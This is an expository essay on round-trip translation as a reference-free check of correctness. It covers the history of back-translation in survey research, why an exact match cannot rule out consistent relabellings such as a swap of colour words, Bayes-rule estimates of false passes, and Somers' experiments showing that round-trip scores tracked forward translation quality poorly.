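# Round-trip consistency as a test of correctness when no reference answer exists

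## What a round-trip check is and what it is asked to show

A round-trip check tests a translation by translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. The person comparing them needs to read only that language, and the check requires no reference translation. Psychologists were using the procedure for questionnaires and interviews by the 1960s. Users of free web translators later took it up, and researchers now apply it to language models, including models that write code or edit documents.

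### One sentence out and back

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models in 30 languages, gives an example of a sentence that should change little when translated into another language and back: "The children played in the yard until dinner was ready." A French translation might read *Les enfants ont joué dans la cour jusqu'à ce que le dîner soit prêt*. A second translator, who has never seen the English, might turn that into "The children played in the courtyard until dinner was ready." Someone who knows no French can compare the two English sentences and see that "yard" has become "courtyard", a change most readers would accept. If the French had said *déjeuner*, the sentence would probably have come back with "lunch" in it, and the same reader would have caught the error in the French.

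The English sentence at the start is the source. The French is the forward output, whose correctness is in question. The return step is the translation back into English, and a language model that does this is the return model. A reference is a trusted answer, usually a person's, to compare an output with. The round trip doesn't use one, so it is a form of reference-free evaluation. The similarity function is the rule for deciding how well the source and the returned text match.

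Write *x* for a source, *f* for the forward step and *g* for the return step. The forward output is then *f*(*x*) and the returned text is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Over a set of *n* texts, the round-trip score is the average similarity:

score = (1/*n*) · Σ sim( *g*(*f*(*xᵢ*)), *xᵢ* )

The forward output enters this formula only through *g*, so the score depends on both translations and is computed without examining the French itself. *SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for finding faults in translation software, acknowledges that when a sentence comes back damaged, it is unclear which translation caused the damage.

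In M-GATE, the same model translates in both directions. It is first given an English sentence and asked for a translation with no explanations. It is then asked to translate the result back into English in a separate request, without any context from the first. The requests must be separate because a model that could see the source could simply repeat it. Burkert and colleagues send the same 100 English texts through 29 languages in this way. They exclude some kinds of sentence, including puns that depend on English sounds and sentences with a deliberate double meaning. A translator usually has to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence, so the round trip would lose some of the meaning even if the translation were good.

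### Measuring the match

The simplest similarity functions count overlap. BLEU (2002) counts how many of the words and short word sequences in one text also occur in the other, and penalises texts that are too short. chrF (2015) does much the same with short runs of characters, so "played" and "playing" count as a partial match. Both were designed to compare a translation with a reference, but in a round trip the source text replaces the reference. They take little computation and give repeatable results, but good paraphrases score lower. This is a serious fault in a round trip, because the sentence is translated twice and either translator may reword it.

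Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two sentences rather than their wording. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A standard formula measures how close the two lists are. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) proposed this comparison for round trips.

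Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme of penalties for translation errors. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a version that deducts 1 point for a minor error, such as an awkward phrase, 5 for a major error that alters the meaning, and 25 for a critical error, such as an invented passage or a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it scores at least 80. The paper's benchmark, LiT, is harsher than a single round trip because each English text goes through four languages in turn before it returns to English.

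A language-model judge is a model given both texts and instructions for scoring them. Skorobogat and colleagues use one to assign the MQM penalties. Burkert and colleagues average the 1-to-5 scores of three small models from different companies, and for most sources they also tell the judges what meaning must be preserved. In one of their examples, a speaker denies calling a man a liar but remarks that his figures do not match the source documents. A returned sentence scores 5 if it keeps the implied accusation and 3 if it keeps the words but loses the accusation.

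On a sample of 300 round trips, the average score from these three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists. This is good evidence that the judges can compare two English sentences. It doesn't show how good the intermediate translation was, because the linguists, like the judges, scored the English pair.

### Why people want the check

People have to write reference translations, and for most languages few exist. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Google's researchers judged it infeasible to collect references for more than a thousand languages. Instead, they translated English sentences into each language and back, and computed chrF against the originals. A system that left the sentences in English would get a perfect score, so they discarded every round trip whose middle text a language-identification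 program did not recognise as the right language. Of the 630 languages that still had a valid score, 268 scored above 30, which the researchers tentatively called "hopeful quality". They took a second threshold of 50 from the lowest score among the languages in which they had trained the system on human translations, and 147 of the 630 languages reached it.

The other reason is that the person who needs the translation often cannot read it. A bilingual reader could check it, but may be hard to find or too expensive to consult for every sentence. A language model could also judge it, but models are least reliable as judges in languages with little training data, where human readers are scarce too. With a round trip, the judge compares English with English. Skorobogat and colleagues add that the judge then does not need to be more capable than the model being tested, which helps when testing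 the strongest models available.

### From questionnaires to web translators

The standard account of the procedure is Brislin (1970), *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*. Brislin, a psychologist, wanted to put the same questions to people in different languages. His study used 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who together spoke ten languages besides English and translated or back-translated six essays. In the procedure, one bilingual translates an English questionnaire, and a second translates it back without seeing the original. If the two English versions are identical, that will "suggest" that the translation is equivalent to the original.

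Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, sets out the three reasons Brislin gave for doubting a match between the original text and its back-translation. Both translators may habitually pair words that are not equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". The second translator may make sense of a poor translation. Or the first translator may have kept the grammar of the source language, producing a text that can still be translated back but is useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

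Brislin therefore used the comparison of the two English texts as one test out of five. Bilingual raters also compared the original with the translation itself, and readers answered questions about the translated passages. In another test, people followed translated instructions for making a picture out of blue and green paper, colours for which Palauan, one of the languages in the study, has a single word. In the last test, bilinguals answered a questionnaire in one language, the other, or a mixture of the two, and Brislin checked whether their answers agreed. Preparing that questionnaire in Chamorro, the local language of Guam, took three rounds of translation and back-translation, six translators and more than 200 hours. The English changed too, because Brislin was willing to rewrite questions that would not translate.

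Three years later Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, tried the method on aircraft maintenance manuals translated into Vietnamese. An instruction to perform a test "in flight station" came back as one to carry it out "while in flight". A reader who knew no Vietnamese could see the discrepancy but could not tell which translator had caused it. Sinaiko and Brislin compared back-translation with two alternatives, asking questions about the translated text and having someone do a repair by following it. They rated back-translation the cheapest of the three methods and the least trustworthy, and advised always combining it with another. Health researchers nevertheless came to treat back-translation as close to a gold standard for questionnaires, a status Coulthard thinks it never earned.

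Free translation programs on the web then let anyone run the test. *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* (van Zaanen and Zwarts) describes the layperson's reasoning that a good system should reproduce the original text exactly or almost exactly. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) called the technique "popular but questionable" and found it a poor predictor of quality. Casual users skipped much of Brislin's procedure. They had no second bilingual to consult about a discrepancy and were unlikely to follow up with a comprehension test.

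The older name, back-translation, has since acquired a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. In 2016, Sennrich and colleagues used it for a way of making training data. To train an English-to-German system, one takes German text written by people, translates it into English by machine, and adds the pairs to the training set, with the English as the input and the German as the target output. This method translates the text only once and does not compare the result with the original, so it does not test whether the translation is correct.

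### Faithful, and faithful enough for what

Here, a translation counts as correct if it is faithful to its source, whether or not the source is true. If a leaflet gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a translation that gives the same wrong dose is correct and should pass. A translation that corrected the dose without saying so would be truer but unfaithful, and a round trip that exposed the change would be working as it should. Faithfulness can also be narrower than quality. Burkert and colleagues score only whether the meaning survives and ignore style, so a clumsy translation can earn full marks.

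How reliable the check must be depends on how its result will be used, and ranking systems is the least demanding use. Sinaiko and Brislin compared three translations of the same helicopter manual, and Vietnamese airmen best understood the one whose back-translation had the fewest errors. Out of ten questions, the airmen answered an average of 6.1 from the best translation, 4.3 from the next and 2.6 from the worst, and a Vietnamese linguist ranked the three in the same order. Skorobogat and colleagues ranked six language models by their round trips and compared the result with LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six models means that two adjacent models swapped places. A ranking can be right even if the check misjudges many individual sentences, provided the mistakes do not favour one system over another. However, when each model translates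 its own output back, the ranking reflects the forward and back translations combined.

An alarm has to apply to a particular output. *SemMT*, for example, uses round trips to flag sentences that a translation program has probably got wrong. Such a check can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm rejects a correct forward output, perhaps because the return step spoiled it, and someone then has to check it. A false pass accepts a wrong output. If a person was going to read everything anyway, an alarm that misses some errors can still be useful for deciding what to read first.

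A certificate is a result strong enough for someone to accept a single output without further checking. A false pass does its full damage here because nobody looks at the output again. People easily start using scores this way. Skorobogat and colleagues mention a convention that a translation with an MQM score above 80 is fit for purpose, while one with a lower score should go to a human reviewer. Sending low-scoring translations to a reviewer uses the score as an alarm, but releasing high-scoring ones unread uses it as a certificate, which requires much better evidence. LiT's judge also compares English with English, so a high score there rates the back-translated text rather than the intermediate translation.

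Sceptics of round-trip checks, including Somers as well as van Zaanen and Zwarts, hold that a round trip is a poor guide even to a system's general quality. Defenders reply that this is less true with newer translation models and better similarity functions. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, report that round trips help to predict the scores of forward translations. A third position makes a stronger claim about a narrower set of cases. When the source and the returned text are both in a formal language, a computer can sometimes prove them equivalent, and a pass might then certify that the output is correct. The disagreements are about how often wrong outputs pass, whether a good average is a reason to trust a single output, and how useful the check remains once developers train models to pass it.

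## What a passed check proves, by logic and by probability

A wrong translation can pass even when the source comes back word for word. Suppose a system swaps the words for red and blue when it translates between English and French, in both directions. It translates "Cut the red wire" as *Coupez le fil bleu*, which means "Cut the blue wire". Translating back, it turns *bleu* into "red" and returns the original sentence. The two English sentences are identical, so no comparison between them can reveal the mistake.

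### What follows from an exact match

An exact match means that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. The return step *g* undoes the forward step *f* on the text *x*, and mathematicians call such a *g* a left inverse of *f*. If many different texts match, the French must preserve the differences between them in some form that *g* can decode. If *f* had given two of those texts the same translation, *g* could not have returned both correctly.

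The equation doesn't show whether a French speaker would decode the French text in the same way. A cipher passes perfectly because decrypting undoes encrypting. So does an untranslated copy, which Google's researchers had to screen out. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) consider such copying unlikely in models with ordinary training, though it could arise if developers trained a model to maximise its round-trip score.

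The colour swap is one instance of a general argument. Take any pair of steps *f* and *g* that passes, and let *h* be any reversible relabelling of the French, such as exchanging *rouge* and *bleu* wherever they occur. Now build a new system that translates with *f* and then applies *h*. For the return, it undoes *h* and then translates with *g*. Its returned text is

*g*( *h*⁻¹( *h*( *f*(*x*) ) ) ) = *g*( *f*(*x*) )

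which is exactly what the old system returned. Every similarity function therefore gives the two systems the same score, and a more perceptive judge of English cannot separate them. For ten colour words there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible arrangements, all with the same round-trip score, and at most one of them gets every colour right.

### Ruling out the relabelled versions

One remedy is to require that the outputs also look like ordinary French. Image translation researchers have studied this combination closely. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which can learn to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras from two unmatched collections. During training, the generated zebras must be indistinguishable, as a group, from real ones. A network could meet this requirement while pairing horses with zebras at random,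 so the method also requires each picture to come back from a round trip nearly unchanged, which is called cycle consistency.

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) point out in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* that the two requirements together still allow relabelling. In their example, a network that turns handbags into shoes of a similar style could turn striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes. Both patterns would still appear among the shoes, and every striped bag would come back striped. The swap works if the two patterns are about equally common. Red and blue wires probably are too, so someone who checked only that the French looked normal wouldn't notice if the colours were swapped.

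Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, work out how many solutions remain. They define a symmetry of a collection as a reversible reshuffling that leaves every kind of image as common as before. Combining a perfect solution with any symmetry gives another perfect solution, and any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one symmetry, so there are as many perfect solutions as symmetries. When images vary continuously, as in lighting or object size, there are infinitely many.

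They also showed that a network can learn one of the unwanted solutions. They trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the obvious solution is to leave every digit unchanged. The network instead learned to swap some of them, turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2, and still reconstructed the originals when translating back.

Extra constraints can shrink the set of solutions. CycleGAN has an optional penalty for altering an image that already belongs to the target collection. Moriakov and colleagues tried this on brain scans, where the original training objective scarcely distinguished an output from its mirror image. A heavier penalty reduced that confusion but did not always bring the outputs closer to the true scans. Galanti and colleagues propose simplicity as the constraint, because a network usually needs extra layers to scramble which inputs go with which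 outputs. In their toy problem of mapping one line segment onto another, infinitely many mappings meet both requirements, but a very small network can represent only two of them, one that maps the segment straight across and one that reverses it.

*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) obtains a unique solution by treating the task as optimal transport, which means choosing the mapping that moves the inputs least by some measure. This solution is correct only if the true mapping is also the one that moves the inputs least. Nothing guarantees this between languages, where the most similar-looking word can be the wrong one. For example, the German word *Gift* means "poison".

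Information about correct answers is more dependable. If researchers can label both collections, they can require each group of images to match its counterpart, and far fewer relabellings preserve every group at once. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that, under certain conditions, a single correct pair is enough to identify the true mapping. They assume that this mapping is smooth and reversible, and that each input feature affects only some of the output features, in a pattern that lets its influence be isolated. These assumptions and the requirement that the outputs match the target collection leave a finite number of candidates, and a randomly drawn correct pair eliminates all the wrong ones with probability one. In practice, they find that up to ten pairs usually suffice for images of 128 by 128 pixels.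 The theorem doesn't transfer directly to sentences, which do not vary smoothly. It also requires a correct pair, which is a reference answer of the kind the round trip was supposed to make unnecessary.

Knowledge of the world can do some of the same work. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, study how to translate an unknown language by choosing the translator whose outputs are most plausible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times likelier than the same sentence with "father". A translator that exchanged the two parents would soon produce sentences that looked wrong. In one of their mathematical models, every sentence has the form "A eats B", and the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

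log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) · √( *r* log *n* / *m* )

Here *n* and *r* are the numbers of animals in the target and source languages, *d* is the average number of facts about each animal, *α* measures how much the two languages agree on those facts, and *m* is the number of source sentences. More text shrinks the second term but has no effect on the first, which is small only when the languages contain many facts and agree on enough of them. Two species with the same prey and predators would remain interchangeable no matter how much text there was. Wire colours are often interchangeable too, since a repair manual with red and blue swapped throughout can be just as plausible as the original.

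In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) examine the forward output. They translate a text one segment at a time and ask a language model whether the translated segments make more sense in their original order or shuffled. A fluent translation with no connection to the source should do no better than chance. In experiments on human languages with little data, the test's scores correlated highly with reference-based scores. The test can therefore expose a translation that is entirely invented, but it would miss a consistent swap of colours, because the original order would still make just as much sense.

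Ordinary translation systems learn from human translations, or from huge amounts of text in both languages, so more than the round trip constrains most of their vocabulary. A wholesale colour swap is very unlikely in such a system. Small relabellings are more plausible, such as Brislin's worry that two translators would both pair "amigo" with "friend" out of habit. The relabelling argument proves that a pass cannot rule these out, but it doesn't show how common they are.

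### When an error shows in the returned text

Each step of the round trip can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The return step counts as right if it translates the forward output faithfully, including any mistakes in it.

| Forward output | Return step | Usual result | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass | False alarm, if the return step had to guess at a detail or the comparison penalises a paraphrase |
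| Right | Wrong | False alarm | Pass, if the comparison overlooks the damage |
| Wrong | Right | Failure that exposes the error | False pass, if right and wrong outputs both return as the source |
| Wrong | Wrong | Failure | False pass, if the second mistake undoes the first |

Someone who sees only the result cannot tell which row it belongs to. Allamanis and colleagues accept this ambiguity and use the same model for both steps, because a model that is good at writing code would score poorly if a different model gave it poor descriptions.

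*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies round trips to document editing in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52. The paper states two conditions for a forward error to show. The return step must turn different inputs into different outputs, so that a wrong forward result does not come back looking the same as a right one. It must also not introduce an error that cancels the forward error.

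Different English sentences can have the same Finnish translation, because Finnish has one word, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". Suppose a Finnish text says *Hän on lääkäri* about someone whose sex it never mentions, and the English translation is "He is a doctor". The translation has added a fact that the source does not support. But the correct Finnish for "He is a doctor" is *Hän on lääkäri*, so the sentence returns unchanged, as it would from "She is a doctor". The return translator has made no mistake, so a more skilful one would not help and might even make the false pass more certain.

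A distinction that exists only in the source language causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. German has a formal "you", *Sie*, and an informal one, *du*. *Können Sie mir helfen?* becomes "Can you help me?", which is a good translation because English has no everyday pronoun that would preserve the difference. But the English doesn't indicate which form to use in the return step. If the result is *Kannst du mir helfen?*, a careful German reader will see that the formality has changed. The same pair of languages can therefore give false passes in one direction and false alarms in the other.

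In the colour swap, the errors cancel because the return step makes the forward mistake in reverse. Laban and colleagues consider such cancellation improbable because language models behave partly at random and do not systematically make errors that cancel. This is plausible for slips, such as a dropped line in a ledger, but less so for a misunderstanding that the model brings to both steps. They also report that when they inspected documents by hand, low scores consistently corresponded to real damage. This is evidence against false alarms, but it cannot show that false passes are rare, because false passes get high scores.

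Questionnaires translated by humans provide some evidence on both kinds of mistake. Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, examined 1,321 items from 37 medical questionnaires translated from English into Ukrainian. Reviewers compared the originals with the back-translations and queried 43% of the items, but only 10% of all items were changed as a result, so about three-quarters of the queries led to no change. Some of those may have been real errors that the translator defended, but many were probably false alarms. In one case "restless" came back as "anxiety", and the translator insisted that the Ukrainian was adequate.

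Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, had native speakers check the translations themselves, not just the English texts, using material from a 2012 European survey on quality of life. Back-translation uncovered some problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. When other people repeated the comparison of originals with back-translations, they did not consistently find the same flaws.

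### How much a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of right outputs that pass, and the share of wrong outputs that pass, called the false-pass rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones pass. Then 810 right outputs and 40 wrong ones pass, so 4.7% of the 850 passes are wrong. Of the 150 outputs that fail, 60 are wrong, or 40%.

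The check is already useful as an alarm at these rates. A reviewer who reads only the 150 failures finds 60 of the 100 errors, whereas 150 outputs picked at random would contain about 15. As a certificate it is much weaker, because one pass in 21 is wrong. If the other figures stay the same, the false-pass rate changes the result as follows:

| False-pass rate | Outputs that pass | Wrong among passes | Wrong among failures |
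|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 8% | 818 | 0.98% | 51% |
| 40% | 850 | 4.7% | 40% |
| 80% | 890 | 9.0% | 18% |

With a false-pass rate of 80%, the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is barely below the original 10%. To bring that share below 1%, the false-pass rate must be no more than about 8%.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of right outputs that pass and *b* the false-pass rate, then

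share of passes that are wrong = *e**b* / ( *e**b* + (1 − *e*)*a* )

Reducing false alarms does little to lower the share of passes that are wrong. If every right output passed instead of 90%, and 40% of wrong outputs still passed, 4.3% of passes would still be wrong. A better return model can therefore raise round-trip scores considerably without making a pass much more trustworthy. The starting error rate matters far more. If 300 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the original check would leave 16% of passes wrong. A pass is therefore least reliable in languages where models perform badly, which are the languages where people most want a reference-free check.

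A stricter comparison makes a pass more reliable but rejects more correct outputs. If a user required a match so close that only half the right outputs and 5% of the wrong ones passed, about 1.1% of passes would be wrong, but 450 good translations would fail. Being stricter also helps only when differences appear in the returned text, so it would not help in the *hän* example, where the text returns unchanged.

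### Adding a second return model

Another way to make the test harder is to have two models translate each output back and accept it only if both returned texts match the source. Suppose each model passes 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Then 729 of the 900 right outputs (81%) and 16 of the 100 wrong ones (16%) pass both checks. About 2.1% of the accepted outputs are wrong, less than half the share with one model. Adding a third independent model would lower this to just under 1%, but the test would then reject 244 of the right outputs.

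If the two models make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 4.7%. Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose 30 of the 40 false passes are like the *hän* sentence, so that every competent return model lets them through, and that the models differ independently on everything else. A second model then lowers the share of passes that are wrong only to 4.1%. A third raises it to 4.4%, because it rejects more right outputs but almost no more wrong ones.

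Using a second model for the return trip therefore guards better against cancelling errors than against lost distinctions. A model that had learned French colours correctly would translate *Coupez le fil bleu* as "Cut the blue wire", which would expose the swap. Moriakov and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, where they find the symmetry that separates two perfect solutions by mapping forward with one and back with the other. The method can't detect a relabelling that both models share. Models from different companies may well share some, since they learn from much of the same text.

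Agreement between human back-translators can also mislead. The guidelines that Tyupa describes call for two independent back-translators. For "restless", one wrote "anxiety" and the other "concerned", but the translator stood by the original wording. The similarity between the two back-translations did not settle who was right.

The relabelling argument is compatible with any false-pass rate from zero to 100%, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. Sceptics and defenders of the method therefore disagree largely about how high the rate is for real systems and real errors. The rate cannot be calculated from the number of passes, because the 850 passes in the example could equally have been 846 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. Estimating it requires collecting outputs already known to be wrong and counting how many pass. These outputs must be typical of the system's mistakes, and even if none pass,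 it takes 36 of them to be 95% confident that the rate is below 8%.

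## The case against: round-trip scores that did not follow translation quality

Some early critics of round-trip checks argued from the way translation programs worked. Others compared round-trip scores with the quality of the forward translations and found little connection. Survey researchers, who used human translators, separately pointed to errors that back-translation missed in questionnaires. These early critics did not try to estimate a false-pass rate.

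### Early warnings

*A Machine Translation System for the Target Language Inexpert* (Huang, 1990) describes a program for people who have to send a text in a language they cannot read. Huang calls back-translation the "seemingly most natural way" for such a user to check the output, but rejects it as unreliable.

Programs of that period analysed a sentence with one grammar and built its translation with another. If both grammars also worked in reverse, translating back would retrace the forward step and produce something close to the source, however bad the translation was. Huang's longer paper of the same year, *Machine Translation In A Monolingual Environment*, gives the example "John liked the girl in the park". A program might wrongly turn this into Chinese that means "John, in the park, liked the girl". Running the same grammars in reverse would restore the English exactly, and the user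 would think the translation perfect. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that real grammars were fully reversible, and Huang left the question open. The same problem could arise without reversible grammars, because the English sentence has both meanings and a second translator who worked only from the Chinese could easily write the same ambiguous English.

If a program used separate grammars for analysis and generation, the return step could make its own mistakes, so a correct Chinese sentence might come back wrong. But Huang accepted that a badly damaged sentence can expose a bad translation. According to a 1989 newspaper story, Margaret Thatcher tested a company's system with a sentence about the honour and pleasure of visiting the company. The sentence came back as "this company, having been visited by me today, is honourable".

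The alternative in both papers is to question the user about the source. Given "The talented conductor dated a young star", the program asks whether "conductor" means someone who collects fares. If the user says no, it suggests someone who conducts an orchestra, then moves on to "dated" and "star". The user needs only English to answer. But the answers confirm only that the program has interpreted the source correctly, and the user must still trust it to write correct Chinese.

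T. A. O'Connell gave similar advice in 2001 on an IBM website for people preparing their pages for machine translation. In the passage Somers quotes, O'Connell calls it "a common misunderstanding" that back-translation can reveal how usable a system is. O'Connell points out that it is hard to tell which translation caused an error, and that any error in the first causes more trouble in the second. This compounding makes a system look worse than it is, whereas Huang's reversible grammars make it look better.

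### Good translations that fail and bad ones that pass

By 2005 specialists widely agreed that round-trip translation was a bad technique, though lay users commonly recommended it. Somers found little or no published work that tested it. He began by giving three reasons to doubt it and illustrated two of them with Babelfish, a free web translator.

The return step may cause a bad round trip. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian as *Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page*. Somers judged this quite acceptable, apart from a possible gender error in *il nostro*, but it came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A website owner who knew no Italian would probably have rejected a usable sentence.

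A bad translation can also produce a good round trip. Babelfish translated the idiom "tit for tat" into Portuguese as *melharuco para o tat*, which is meaningless. It apparently translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" in English. Translating the phrase back into English gave "tit for tat" again, a perfect match.

His remaining objection is to the standard of comparison, since nobody would expect even two human translators, one working in each direction, to reproduce the source word for word. This objection applies more to word-overlap measures than to judges who compare meanings.

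Somers also gave examples in which the check seems to work. "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" went into Russian and came back as "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak", and the Russian was reasonable. The opening of the song "Waltzing Matilda", in which a jolly swagman camps beside a billabong, returned as "the cheerful tramp has broken camp about a mouth of the river". The river mouth was already in the Russian, so that change was a forward error, though a small one. But the Russian correctly said that the tramp had pitched camp, and the return step reversed the sense by translating the verb literally as "broke". A reader who knew only English would see both changes but could not tell that the more serious one arose in the return step.

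He concluded that a single round trip, good or bad, cannot show whether the forward translation was good. But he thought it reasonable to hope that the errors would average out over a longer text, and he designed two experiments to test this.

### Five systems and four texts

The first experiment concerned a user who wants to choose the best of several free translators. Somers gave Babelfish, Freetranslation, Systran, ProMT and Worldlingo the same four texts of about 100 sentences. Two came from French tourist-office websites, for Marseille and the ski resort of Barèges, and the systems translated these into English. The other two were passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which they translated from English into German and from French into English respectively. Each system then translated its own output back.

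This produced 20 forward translations and 20 returned texts. He scored the forward translations against references and the returned texts against the sources, using BLEU and an F-score. The F-score also measures word overlap, combining the share of a translation's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that the translation contains. If round trips were a good guide to translation quality, systems with high forward scores would also have high round-trip scores.

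The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU scores was −0.04, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. For the F-scores it was 0.61, which Somers considered "nowhere near useful" for choosing a system. At that level, round-trip scores account for about 37% of the variation in forward scores. Even this may overstate the method's usefulness, because the figure pools four texts and some of the agreement could come from differences between them. A user with one text to translate needs the systems ranked correctly for that text. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward score came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip.

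The returned text often scored higher than the forward translation, and the gap was widest where the forward translation was worst. Somers wrote that, if anything, a high round-trip score indicated either the best system or the worst. A user would need some other way to tell the two apart before acting on the score. He also noted that the differences between some of the systems were small, which makes any ranking of them unreliable.

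### Easy and hard texts

The second experiment kept the system fixed and varied the text. Website designers had started to add links to free translators, so they had reason to ask which pages would translate well. Linguists had lists of features that give translation programs trouble, such as parenthetical remarks in the middle of a sentence, but these lists meant little to ordinary users. A round trip would be a simpler test if it could separate easy texts from hard ones.

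Somers used three texts from the first experiment as the hard ones, leaving out Barèges. For the easy ones he chose the story of Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts, and sentences from a tourist phrase book. He first replaced the capitals in the forecasts with ordinary lettering and restored missing accents. Freetranslation, which had been neither the best nor the worst of the five systems, translated all six texts in both directions.

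The forward BLEU scores separated the two groups as expected, with the easy texts scoring higher. The round-trip scores put all six texts at about the same level of difficulty, so a designer who relied on round-trip BLEU would have judged a parliamentary debate about as safe to translate as a phrase book. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score.

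### Why poor translations scored well

Somers attributed the high scores of poor translations to word-for-word translation. When a system could not analyse a sentence, it replaced each word with its most general equivalent, and the return step then mapped those equivalents back to the original words. The German translation could be nonsense and still produce most of the original English words when translated back.

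His example is a sentence from the European Parliament in which the speaker is pleased that the courts have acquitted a man and made it clear that access to environmental information is a constitutional right in Russia too. In the German, "made it clear" became *hat es reinigt gemacht*, an ungrammatical phrase built on the verb for cleaning. The back-translation included "the courts it released have has cleans made". It still contained about two-thirds of the words in the source, and this sentence alone would score 0.5882 on BLEU's scale from 0 to 1.

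BLEU gives a good deal of credit even to a sentence whose words are partly out of order. The two scores were also measured against different texts. Somers compared the forward translation with an independent human translation, which might use quite different words, and the returned text with the source its words had come from. A word-for-word system scores lower in the first comparison and higher in the second. A better system may do the opposite, because natural German often requires a different construction, and the English that comes back may keep some of it.

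The Russian courts sentence and "tit for tat" failed for different reasons. Any reader could have seen that the returned English for the courts sentence was badly wrong, so the fault lay in the similarity function. A better similarity function can prevent only this kind of failure, because the returned English for "tit for tat" showed no sign of a problem. The correlations do not separate the two kinds.

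### Several systems at once

In 2006, Van Zaanen and Zwarts used translations from several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors. They concluded that round trips still could not measure the quality of a translation system.

This rules out the defense that averaging across systems would fix the method, and it fits the explanation from word-for-word translation. If all the systems translate literally when a sentence is too hard, they will all tend to return the source's words, and averaging will not remove that tendency.

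The study is not a fully independent confirmation, because the two papers came from the same small circle of researchers within about a year of each other. Somers did his work while visiting Macquarie University in Sydney, and he thanks Zwarts and van Zaanen for the programs that calculated his BLEU and F-scores.

### What back-translation missed in questionnaires

In survey research, fluent people usually do both translations and people also compare the two texts, so neither garbled machine output nor BLEU can explain the failures. Behr, a survey methodologist at GESIS, a German social science institute, found both hidden problems and false alarms in checks of a European survey. Behr and Hanke (2019) give an example of each from that study in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*.

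In the successful case, an English item gave fundraising and campaigning as examples of charities' work. The German translator used *Wahlkampf* for "campaigning", but the word refers only to elections. The back-translation had "election campaigning", so comparing it with the original exposed the mistake.

The missed error was in the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". It came back as "I've felt low and depressed", which looks like a harmless paraphrase. But the German translation used *depressiv*, which is closer to the medical condition than to ordinary low spirits. The milder word is *deprimiert*. "Depressed" is a natural English translation of both, so a better back-translator would probably not have exposed the problem, as with the Finnish *hän*. Respondents who had only been sad might hesitate to agree with the German statement, and the survey would then record a difference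 between countries that the translation had caused.

In the false alarm, the translation was correct, but the social activities of "a club, society or an association" came back as the activities of "an association, a collective or a federation". Languages classify such organisations differently, so a list of near-synonyms is unlikely to come through two translations unchanged.

The examples show that both kinds of mistake occur even with skilled translators, but not how common each is. Questionnaires are also unusually demanding to translate, because a shade of meaning that would not matter in a news report can change people's answers. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Overview*, cite an analysis of five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their health. Translators had rendered the answer "fair" inconsistently, and this alone produced different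 patterns of response.

### What survey researchers advise instead

Mohler and colleagues wrote that overview for the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a handbook on the University of Michigan's website. They state that back-translation, "although recommended in the past", does not fit the latest research on translation. They recommend a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Two or more translators work independently, each on all or part of the questionnaire. Reviewers then discuss the drafts with the translators, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready. The team tests the questions on respondents before the survey begins and records its decisions throughout.

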